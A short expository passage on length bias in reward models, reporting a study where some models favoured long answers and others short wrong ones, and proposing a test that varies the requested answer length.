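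Correcting for length can go too far. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether the length of a correct answer affects how often reward models prefer it to a wrong one. Every model had some length bias. An older one couldn't tell right from wrong at ordinary lengths, but favoured correct answers much more often when they were wordy. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a correct one. Data can also push models towards short answers, as in the benchmark where Ravuru and Srivastava found that long answers were much more likely to be rejected.

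The test in *One Bias After Another* treats length as irrelevant, which is right when both versions of an answer are equally suitable. Testing whether a reward model uses length properly would also require varying what the user asks for. The four-way test could do this by comparing a short and a long answer on two prompts, one where the user wants a single sentence and one where the user wants a full explanation. A reward model that always prefers long answers, or always short ones, would get half of the comparisons right but never both prompts.
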